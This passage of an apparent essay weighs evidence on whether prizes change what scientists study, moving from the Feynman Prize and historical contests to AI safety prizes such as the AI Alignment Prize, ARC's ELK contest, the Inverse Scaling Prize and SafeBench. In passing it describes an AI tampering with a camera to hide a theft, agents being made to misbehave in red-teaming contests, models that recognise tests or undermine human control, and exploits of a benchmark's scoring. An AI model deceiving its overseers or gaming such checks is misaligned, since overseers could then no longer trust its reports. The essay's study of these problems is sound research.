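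Grants could also explain why prizewinning topics grow faster, because funding agencies may favour the same topics as juries. Jin and colleagues checked this for 2,853 topics with NIH grants. Before the award, the prizewinning topics had about as many grants as their matches or slightly fewer, and the number stayed flat afterwards. Prizewinning topics still grew faster than their matches when all the matches had NIH grants too. The gap was smaller in that comparison, but perhaps only because medical topics respond less to prizes.

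Shinn and Marcovich saw the Feynman Prize as part of Drexler's strategy for winning public money. The NIH's record gives some reason to doubt that prizes help with this, because on average the agency did not give more grants to a topic after it won a prize. But most of the federal money for nanotechnology came through other agencies.

Prizes probably have some effect and juries probably have some foresight. If so, 40 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

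### Which prizes went with the most growth

Jin and colleagues found that topics grew more after prizes that were specific to one discipline, honoured recent work or paid money. They counted a prize as discipline-specific if at least 85 per cent of its winners came from the same discipline. After allowing for other features of the prize and the topic, topics with discipline-specific prizes had about 7 per cent more papers in year ten than topics with general ones. Cash prizes were associated with about 4 per cent more papers than prizes without cash.

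The size of a cash prize seems to affect how many newcomers a topic attracts. In a simpler comparison, topics whose prizes paid more than the median amount had about 7 per cent more newcomers than topics whose prizes paid nothing. For smaller sums, the difference was under 2 per cent and too small to distinguish from zero. Topics with small cash prizes did have more continuing researchers, so these prizes may help to keep people in a topic without attracting many newcomers. But it is also possible that larger prizes go to more promising topics.

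Recency had the strongest association of the three, but it is hard to interpret. The preprint's supplement defines "recency" as the number of years the winner had already worked on the topic before the award, and its coefficient is positive. Taken literally, this means that ten more years of earlier work went with about 15 per cent more papers, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. The researchers may have reversed the scale before calculating this, though they do not say so in the definition. Their data are public, so someone could check, but until then this result is a poor reason to favour recent work.

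### What happens to the winner's neighbours

A prize might help one scientist at the expense of others working on similar problems. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart looked for this effect after 393 scientists won appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which are among the highest honours for mid-career American biomedical researchers. For each paper that a winner had published in the two years before the appointment, they used the PubMed database to find about 27 "neighbours", older papers by other people on closely related subjects. They compared each neighbour with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

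The neighbours and their controls had followed almost identical citation trends until the appointment. Afterwards the neighbours received about 7 per cent fewer citations a year than their controls, and their citations never recovered. There was no such loss for neighbours with an author who had worked with the winner before the appointment, but there was for those whose collaboration came later. This suggests that the appointment caused the loss, because nobody at the time could have known about future collaborations.

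Reschke and colleagues think other scientists were avoiding the winner's subjects. Most of the drop in citations came from papers in the same narrow area, and the papers that still cited a neighbour tended to be about less similar subjects than before. Both this finding and the 37 per cent rise in newcomers can be true, because the two studies measured different things. A broad topic can grow while older papers close to the winner's lose citations, especially if newcomers choose problems that the winner has not already claimed.

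In obscure fields, however, an appointment increased citations to the neighbours. These were the 20 to 30 per cent of fields with the fewest citations, or with papers in the least prominent journals. Other scientists seem to have taken the recognition as a sign that the whole subject was worth their time. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found a similar pattern in the winners' own earlier papers. The boost to citations was usually small and brief, but it was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain or the winner had relatively low status.

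This is some of the best evidence for the early Feynman Prizes, because their subjects were obscure and Musgrave was still a student. However, an HHMI appointment carries weight because members of the National Academy of Sciences make almost all the selections, and Foresight had no comparable standing in 1993. Reschke and colleagues recount the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that even the Nobel Prize at first had to get its prestige from winners such as Planck, Einstein and Bohr. A new prize can confer little prestige until it has a list of impressive winners, so the earliest Feynman awards, which people credit with shaping the field, had the least to confer.

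### What happens to the winners

Borjas and Doran found that the Fields Medal draws its winners away from the subjects that won it. They compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early work drew many citations. Luck played a part in who got the medal, since the organisers award only a few every four years and only to mathematicians under about 40. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age cut-off for 2002 by three weeks.

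The medallists and the contenders both published three or four papers a year before the medal. Afterwards the medallists' output fell by about 24 per cent relative to the contenders'. Before the medal, about 5 per cent of each group's papers were outside the mathematician's two main fields and those closely related to them. That share later rose to 25 per cent for the medallists and 10 per cent for the contenders.

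Changing fields explains about half of the lost output. The medal led to roughly 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields, and each of these took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so the medallists lost about 12 per cent of their working year. That time was not necessarily wasted. Stephen Smale, for example, moved from topology to the study of oscillators and helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

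Probably few Feynman Prize winners changed subjects because of the award, though a sponsor who wants more work on one subject might worry about that risk. The Fields Medal brings job offers and enough prestige to make it safe to try new subjects. A $5,000 award from Foresight brought much less freedom, and a chemist with a laboratory full of specialised equipment cannot change subjects as easily as a mathematician. Seeman, Merkle and Freitas all continued the work that Foresight had honoured.

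### Medals and cash in the nineteenth century

Older contests offer better evidence that a prize can work without much money. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) studied the recognition prizes awarded at the Great Exhibition in London's Crystal Palace in 1851. They found that later US patenting rose by 40 per cent for prizewinning technologies compared with other exhibits, even after allowing for earlier trends in each technology. They also looked at technologies featured on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity was probably an important part of the effect.

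The Great Exhibition had about six million visitors, compared with about 200 at Foresight's award banquet. If prizes change what scientists work on mainly through publicity, the Feynman Prize had much less of it to offer.

For a century, the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran inducement prizes for farm machinery. It usually announced the categories a year ahead and tested the entries in practical trials. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 with British patents. Both cash and medals increased the number of patents, but medals had the larger effect, and a gold medal attracted more entries than any other award. The typical cash prize was about a third of the price of a winning machine. Winning was valuable mainly as advertising, because farmers trusted the society's judgement.

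The gold medal result depends on only 16 offers. Six were for harvesting machinery, where British farmers badly wanted to catch up with the Americans, so inventors might have worked hard on those machines anyway. In 1855 the society began something close to an experiment, a three-year rotation with prizes for tillage and drainage machines in one year, cultivation and harvesting machines in the next, and machines that prepared crops and animal feed in the third. Until it dropped the rotation in the 1870s, the society could not simply offer prizes for whichever kind of machine was improving fastest. Brunt and colleagues found even larger effects of cash and gold medals in those years.

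This is much better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the study of 11,000 topics, because the category depended on the calendar. A modern foundation could test its own prize the same way by using a rota or lottery to pick each year's eligible topic.

A sponsor who wants to steer a field wants a prize to draw people from other work, whereas economists usually count it against a prize if inventors merely move from one kind of machine to another. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues found no significant evidence that inventors switched categories to follow the prizes, and concluded that switching could not explain the increase in patents. In the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they concluded that switching explained part of the increase. The contests therefore seem to have steered some inventors and encouraged others to invent more.

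The society also set goals that inventors could nearly reach, whereas no entry has come that close to winning the Feynman Grand Prize. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind cut corn into sheaves. No entry worked well enough, so the judges kept the contest open and awarded the medal the next year to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

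### An estimate for the Feynman Prize

The Feynman Prize does not score especially well on the three features that Jin and colleagues linked to growth.

| Feature | Does the annual Feynman Prize have it? | Difference in papers in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one discipline | Probably not by the study's definition, since chemists, physicists and engineers have all won | 7% more for discipline-specific prizes |
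| For recent work | Yes under its rules, though Seeman had worked on his topic for 15 years | Unclear, because of the problem with the definition |
| Pays money | Yes, but probably less than the median cash prize | About 5% more for small cash prizes than for none |

Suppose, even so, that one of the Feynman Prize's topics did as well as the average in the study, and scientists published 140 papers on it in the tenth year after the award instead of the 100 they would have published without the prize. The difference would be almost impossible to see in the totals for nanotechnology. If each paper used $100,000 of grant money, which is only an assumption, the extra 40 would account for $4 million, or about half of one per cent of the $710 million that the US government requested for nanotechnology in 2003. If all 18 awards up to 2004 had done equally well with topics of the same size, they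 would have added 720 papers a year, accounting for about 10 per cent of that budget. This would be a remarkable return on the prize money, but it would still be hard to detect while federal funding was nearly tripling in four years.

The timing makes things worse because by 2003 and 2005, ten years after the first two prizes, the National Nanotechnology Initiative was well under way. Most of chemistry did not qualify for the new money, so a researcher who compared Seeman's topic with other topics in chemistry might credit the prize with growth that the government had paid for. Matching topics on the ten years before the prize would not prevent this mistake, since the initiative did not exist in those years. The researcher would have to compare Seeman's topic with other nanoscale topics that could draw on the same funds.

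Even then, one topic would prove very little. The 62 per cent success rate in the one-to-one comparisons gives a rough idea of how much topics vary. If the gaps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a third of matched pairs would differ by more than a factor of three after ten years even without a prize. Nearly four in ten topics with no prize would reach 140 papers when their match had 100. On the same assumption, a researcher with five matches for each award would need about 55 awards to have a good chance of detecting a true 40 per cent increase, but only about 40 Feynman Prizes are old enough to have a ten-year record.

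The true effect was also probably well below 40 per cent. In the main study, the average increase over the whole decade was 24 per cent, or 14 per cent among NIH-funded topics, and both figures include any growth the juries foresaw. The Feynman Prize paid little and had not yet earned much prestige. But its first topics were obscure, and recognition seems to help obscure topics most. An increase of between zero and 15 per cent seems plausible for the early awards, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

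Such an effect would have made little difference to the shape of DNA nanotechnology, which had two dozen university laboratories in 2008. If the 1995 prize had increased that number by 15 per cent, there would have been about 21 without it, and even with a 40 per cent increase there would have been 17. In mechanosynthesis, if chemists would otherwise have published five papers a year, a 40 per cent increase would have meant only two more.

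## The case for prizes in AI safety research, and their record

Recognition seems to help obscure subjects most, so prizes may do more for AI safety research than for mainstream chemistry. In 2017 few people worked on AI alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the discussion took place on blogs and the web forum LessWrong, and someone with a good idea but no institutional affiliation had few ways to earn money from it.

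### Why organisers wanted prizes

A prize judge only has to read the work submitted, while a grantmaker has to guess from a proposal whether an applicant will produce anything, and is likely to consider the applicant's past work. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) took advantage of this difference when they announced the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for new ideas about aligning future AI systems that are smarter than people. Anyone could submit an entry of any length, as long as they had written it themselves and first published it online during the contest. When a professional alignment researcher asked whether to leave the contest to others, the organisers said they wanted experts to enter too.

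An open contest can also reach people whom funders have never heard of. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, gave this as a reason for its own contest. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible approaches to its main problem and that many people could probably contribute. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, added in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that ARC feared promising recruits were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

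Organisers also hoped to give the work more standing, which may matter more to researchers than the prize money. Tom Everitt, who won first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, wrote in reply to the results that the recognition was more important than the money.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 in November 2017. Christiano provided the money and made the final decisions, and the organisers said the judging would be subjective. More than 40 entries arrived in two months. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018) that this was much more than they had dared to hope for, and they tripled the payout. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, for a post classifying the ways that pursuing a measurable stand-in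 for a goal can go wrong.

No later round attracted as many entries. The figures come from LessWrong's summary, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, except for the last column, which is the payout divided by the number of entries.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid out | Per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
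| To June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average entry earned more than five times as much in the last round as in the first, yet far fewer people entered. Potential entrants could not know how few rivals they would have, but participation declined even though the guaranteed minimum doubled after the first round.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) because participation kept falling. Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, wrote in the comments that the novelty had worn off and that the prize offered little money or prestige. Slepnev expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. More prestige would have helped, but the organisers had no obvious way to get it, a problem Foresight also had in 1993. Slepnev still thought the prize was a good way to spend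 money and that its main drawback was the time it took, but admitted that working on a project that was not growing was not fun.

Potential entrants offered other explanations. One felt in the second round that the winning entries were too polished to compete with. Another suspected that people did not want to compete with professional researchers who already had funding.

Some readers thought the organisers had given up too early. One argued that a sponsor should promise to keep a prize going for a long time, because nobody will spend six months developing an idea unless they are confident the prize will still exist when they finish. Another suggested that prizes might work if a productive researcher could earn a steady living from them. Foresight has kept the Feynman Prize going, but the prize is too small to live on.

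One contributor, probably Slepnev, eventually concluded that a competition was the wrong way to help beginners because they need small, steady rewards. The contributor thought subsidies for studying and mentoring might work better. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month, but a reader who later searched his posts could not find the write-up.

### A contest about getting AI to tell the truth

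ARC's contest in early 2022 had a much narrower subject, which it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Karnofsky illustrated the problem with an AI that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The AI is very good at predicting what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. But a robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. If the AI can predict the faked picture, it presumably contains information about the tampering. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to report that information honestly.

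The obvious training method, rewarding the AI for correct answers in simple cases that people can check, could teach it either to report what happened in the vault or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both produce the same answers until somebody makes the video misleading, and then nobody can supply correct answers for training. Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour honest reporting.

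ARC judged the proposals by trying to break them. It published a list of hypothetical situations that broke the methods it knew about, and an entry won at least $5,000 if ARC had to come up with a new situation to break it. A proposal that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

One group of entries relied on continuity. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Very little has changed in the vault since the previous attempt, but a viewer who saw the earlier thefts would now believe the diamond was safe. Entrants therefore suggested penalising the AI if its answers changed abruptly when its internal state had changed only slightly. ARC replied by imagining an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences.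 Adding the word "not" would barely change the AI's internal state but could turn a sentence saying the diamond is safe into one saying it isn't, so an honest AI's answers would have to change abruptly.

This let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject ideas quickly without running experiments, but it still had to use its judgement. ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy decisions and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

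ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

ARC had announced that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and Karnofsky wrote that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC had two researchers at the time. The contest would have been a poor return on the money if ARC had only wanted new ideas.

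At least two of the winners now have prominent jobs in the field. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) lists $20,000 for Sam Marks, and $10,000 for Jacob Hilton plus a share of another $5,000. Hilton is now president of the Alignment Research Center. Marks became a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and spoke in that role at an event Durner attended for a later contest. These are two successes from a long list of entrants, and both men may already have known the subject before they entered.

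### Tasks that larger models did worse on

In June 2022 a team at New York University launched a contest that asked for evidence instead of proposals. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe it with "scaling laws". *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* (2022) offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes for important tasks on which larger models do worse. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, such a task might reveal that training encourages behaviour people do not want. Building larger models would then make the problem worse.

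Part of the judging was objective, because the organisers could test models of several sizes and see whether the scores fell as the models got larger. They also had to decide whether the task was important.

One winning task gave familiar symbols new meanings. A typical question set pi equal to 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4, apparently because they had learned the usual value so thoroughly. Another task, "hindsight neglect", described a bet and asked whether taking it had been a good decision. In the examples at the start of each question, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Larger models tended to learn the simpler rule of judging a bet by its result, so they answered incorrectly when a good bet lost.

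*Inverse Scaling Prize* (2022) reported that the first round brought in 43 entries, four of which won Third Prizes. By the end, the organisers had received more than 80 entries and awarded 11 Third Prizes, one more than planned. But they awarded none of the five Second Prizes and kept the $100,000.

Their caution now looks wise. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the contest closed and reported that the model reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. A comment on the *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* quotes this result and mentions a similar reversal in PaLM, a large model from Google. One possible explanation is that such tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models could then do neither task, medium-sized models would do the easier one, and very large models could do the intended one.

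The inverse scaling results were sound for the models the organisers tested, unlike Homme Hellinga's retracted enzyme work, but some did not last. If the judges had given hindsight neglect a $100,000 award as a danger that grows with model size, the award would have been embarrassing within months.

The contest still produced useful research. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents 11 datasets from it and identifies four possible causes of the pattern, including a preference for repeating memorised text over following instructions. The reversals also showed the risk of assuming that a trend across today's models will continue in larger ones. One of the paper's authors is listed only under the pseudonym The Floating Droid, so the contest probably reached some people outside the usual institutions. It is hard to trace what most entrants did next.

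### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, wanted its contest to influence many more people than entered it. CAIS argued that metrics drive machine-learning research, so it is crucial to have benchmarks that track progress on safety. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. If CAIS is right, a prize for a good benchmark could change the work of researchers who have never heard of the prize.

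The Center for AI Safety opened its SafeBench competition in March 2024 and gave entrants 11 months, according to its *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* (2024). The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences provided the $250,000. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025) reported nearly 100 entries and eight winners. Three won $50,000 each, and the other five shared the remaining $100,000.

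The judges chose well, but some winners were already doing well without the prize. One first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can do useful work while under attack. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* (2025) reports that the company and its partners at the Swiss university ETH Zurich had released the benchmark in 2024, presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and attracted a lot of interest. Another first prize went to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes it as the work of a law student and a team of computer science students, guided by three Stanford professors.

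Both groups would have had good reasons to build their benchmarks without the prize. SafeBench's entry period was long enough that the competition could have prompted some of the other entries. The $50,000 might also help a team maintain a benchmark after finishing the paper, work that is less glamorous than creating one.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent contests have set a target and relied on scores or tests as far as possible.

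Several prizes were for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK government's AI Security Institute in which contestants tried to make AI agents misbehave. Five people tied with 924 successful attacks each and were ranked by speed. The top ten won about $54,000 in total, with individual winnings from roughly $2,600 to $9,300. The person in fourth place earned the most because the final ranking was only one way to win money. Offering several ways to win is closer to the steady rewards that the AI Alignment Prize lacked. OpenAI ran another contest to find safety flaws in one of its openly available models, and Durner reported that it drew more than 600 entries despite the slim odds of winning.

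Other contests have asked for research tools. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams build lie detectors for language models that the organisers have induced to lie. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) concerns the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The AI company Martian uses looser criteria, offering prizes and grants for interpretability papers according to how much progress they could make on a list of problems it considers important.

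| Contest | What it rewards | Does it set a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute | Successful attacks on AI agents | Yes |
| OpenAI | New safety flaws in a particular model | Yes |
| Cadenza Labs | Lie detectors for language models | Yes |
| *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* | Interpretability methods | Yes |
| Martian | Papers that make progress on stated problems | Partly, since it leaves the choice of approach open |
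| ARC, 2026 | Accurate predictions of a network's average output | Yes, with a separate prize for ideas |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has returned to prizes with a very different approach. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes ARC's earlier prizes as more pedagogical or less central to its research. ARC now thinks people can make progress on some of its core problems by improving a numerical score. It also wants to find out how far language models can get with such problems, so it encourages contestants to use them.

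In the long term, ARC would like to use an AI system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to work out whether the system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system many times may never produce that situation, and a very capable system might recognise a test. ARC is starting with a much easier problem, using small networks with random weights. Contestants write a program that reads the weights and predicts the network's average output over all random inputs with limited computation.

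They could simply run the network on many inputs and average the results, but this is inefficient. The score is

Score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

and lower is better. When a program samples at random, halving the number of samples roughly doubles the mean squared error. A contestant who uses half the budget this way therefore halves one part of the score and doubles the other, and gains nothing. To improve the score, contestants need a better way to sample or, as ARC hopes, a way to calculate the answer from the weights without sampling at all. ARC already had methods that beat sampling on very wide networks, but they broke down as the number of layers increased.

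AIcrowd, the company running the contest with ARC, ranks the final entries on new networks so that nobody can win by tuning a program to the old ones. But ARC warned from the start that contestants could cheat the software that counts computation. Phase 1 allowed calculations outside that software but penalised them. The organisers banned them in the final phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), and closed entries on 17 October.

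Out of more than $150,000 in prizes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the contribution that most improves its understanding, rather than for the highest score. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it will probably start with the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that made a large difference. It is less interested in code that a language model has optimised and nobody can explain. The separate prize is a sensible precaution, because the program with the best score could teach ARC very little.

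### Would the work have happened anyway?

Judges in all these contests found work they thought worth rewarding, but it is much harder to tell whether the contests changed what anybody worked on. In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, first prize went to Everitt and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. A reader commenting on the results (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) asked why the prize should reward a paper already in the works if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

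Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that good alignment research should get consistent funding whether or not a prize caused it. Refusing to reward work that would have happened anyway would save the sponsor money, but every winner would then have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. This is a good reason to pay people for useful research, but a sponsor who accepts it has largely given up on using the prize to steer what researchers work on.

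Some awards have gone to people funders already knew well. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views about AI, with first prizes of $50,000. Outside the contest, it also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. It had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022.

The best evidence that the AI Alignment Prize changed something comes from its winners. Garrabrant thanked the organisers for motivating him to write a post he had been putting off, though he had already published a shorter version of the idea. Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won in the third round for an essay setting out a mathematical programme of alignment research. She thought she would probably have written it much later or not at all without the prize, because she was usually reluctant to publish without substantial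 theorems. The essay described work she was already doing, but it may have helped others join in. The research organisation ALTER later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same programme, with the possibility of a job.

Another third-round winner was a student who was officially researching how to design molecules by computer. The student had been thinking for months about how to stop an AI from causing unwanted side effects, and had developed the idea for an application to a research centre and for a statistics project. At least one other person considered writing something for the prize but did no extra work. The prize seems to have been better at getting people to write up ideas they already had than at getting them to change subjects.

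The case that prizes changed what people did is stronger for contests that set a specific problem. ARC had only recently published its report on ELK, so few of the 197 proposals could have existed already, and their writers must have spent at least some time on a problem that ARC had chosen. Money was not the only attraction, however. Karnofsky spent a fair amount of time on the problem and submitted proposals that ARC thought were worth $15,000, although he could not accept a prize because he was on ARC's board.

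Shorter contests have also continued to attract entries. The AI Alignment Awards received 118, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* (2023), and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. But a large number of entries shows only that people were willing to try a problem once. Someone who had been on LessWrong for about a month wrote in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that an early award had made them want to try harder. Organisers would have to follow losing entrants as well as winners to find out how often such enthusiasm lasts. The student who won in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize suggested surveying applicants, since one winner's experience might not be typical.

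## The case that prizes would distort AI safety research

Critics of prizes worry that if contests give money and recognition only for work that an organiser can score or test, researchers may spend less of their limited time on other work. Some of the most important work in AI safety, such as predicting how future AI systems will behave, is hard to judge.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

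In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem in ordinary jobs. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who wants the bonus will spend more time on basic skills and less on the other two.

The school has to weigh the extra measured work against the unmeasured work it displaces. In simplified notation, the best rate of bonus is

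Bonus = (V₁ − d × V₂) ÷ (1 + R)

V₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours a teacher takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. R grows with the noise in the measurement and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth $100 to the school but takes half an hour from other teaching worth $200 an hour. The school gains $100 and loses $100, so the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

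Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a stronger result for jobs that are worthless unless somebody does the unmeasurable part well. The best contract for such jobs pays a fixed sum with no bonus. They think this helps explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can easily check a builder's speed but not his care, and nobody wants a careless job done quickly. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. That is probably true of many safety researchers, as Karnofsky's unpaid work on ARC's problem suggests.

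A prize sponsor has much less control than the employer in this model, who sets all of a worker's pay. The critics' argument is therefore stronger when a prize is large, or when winning it helps people get jobs.

The same model suggests a remedy in which an employer with two workers gives one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the remaining tasks, with steadier pay. Funders could copy this by offering prizes for measurable safety research and salaries or grants for the rest. This would probably work less well than in a firm, because researchers can choose which kind of money to pursue.

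### Two problems and one jury

Suppose a sponsor cares about two problems that researchers are equally likely to solve. Solving the second would be twice as valuable, but a solution would be harder to verify.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value of a solution | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that the jury recognises a solution | 90% | 30% |
| Average payment per solution with $10,000 prizes | $9,000 | $3,000 |
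| Prize that makes the average payments equal | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Prize that makes them proportional to value | $10,000 | $60,000 |

If the prizes are equal, a researcher who wants the money should work on the less valuable problem. The prize for the more valuable problem has to be three times as large to remove this incentive, and six times as large if the sponsor wants the payments to reflect the value of the work.

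A tilted prize can still do some good by bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. In this example, the sponsor gains exactly as much from a newcomer to the first problem as it loses when a researcher switches to it from the second. The prize therefore does more good than harm if it attracts more newcomers than switchers. The nineteenth-century contests for farm machinery seem to have attracted both.

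Adjusting the prizes is hard in practice, because the sponsor would need to know that the jury recognises only 30 per cent of real solutions to the second problem, and the jury cannot count the ones it missed. A bigger prize also attracts more bad entries. If the jury accepts 10 per cent of persuasive but mistaken solutions to that problem, and receives three of them for every real one, half of its prizes would go to mistakes. Tripling the prize would then triple the money spent on each mistake.

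It may be better to award prizes later, even though a later award has less influence on what researchers choose to work on. If the jury could recognise 60 per cent of solutions after five years, a second prize of $15,000 would be enough to remove the distortion.

### What safety benchmarks measure

The 90 and 30 per cent figures are invented, but there is evidence that some safety research is much easier to judge than the rest, and that the easy judgements can be misleading. Benchmark scores are among the easiest research results to judge. Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether a better score on a safety benchmark means a safer model or just a more capable one.

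Ren and colleagues combined 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test results that varies most between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. They treated a correlation under 40 per cent as low, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

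| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
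| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −67% |

A sponsor who paid for high scores on the first four would mostly be paying for more capable models, which AI companies are building anyway. The last two are more promising targets because capable models did worse on them, so building a more capable model would not win the prize. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which was collecting entries for SafeBench when the paper came out, so at least one sponsor of a safety prize knew about the problem.

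A contest can avoid much of this problem by giving every entrant the same model to improve. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the results. Across language models, the score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, but they accept that it may still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks on the same subject. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for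 a new model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a scoring rule that a contestant could exploit with a program that always prints the same word. The benchmark R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

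Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it was the worst at recognising harmless records, calling 96 per cent of them unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may not mean much, because that benchmark gives a model that attempts a harmful task and fails the same credit as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviour, so the disagreement does not make any of them invalid. But a sponsor could change the winner by choosing a different benchmark.

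A sponsor could not correct for all this by subtracting the effect of capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also reports that few benchmarks weight harms by severity, so a contest based on these benchmarks could pay as much for preventing minor harms as for preventing serious ones.

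These studies are good evidence that many safety scores are poor targets for a prize, but they do not show that prizes have made researchers chase bad scores. A prize for better benchmarks, like SafeBench, might help fix those scores. But somebody has to judge the benchmarks, and R-Judge's flaw shows how a reasonable-looking scoring rule can go wrong.

### How well researchers judge proposals

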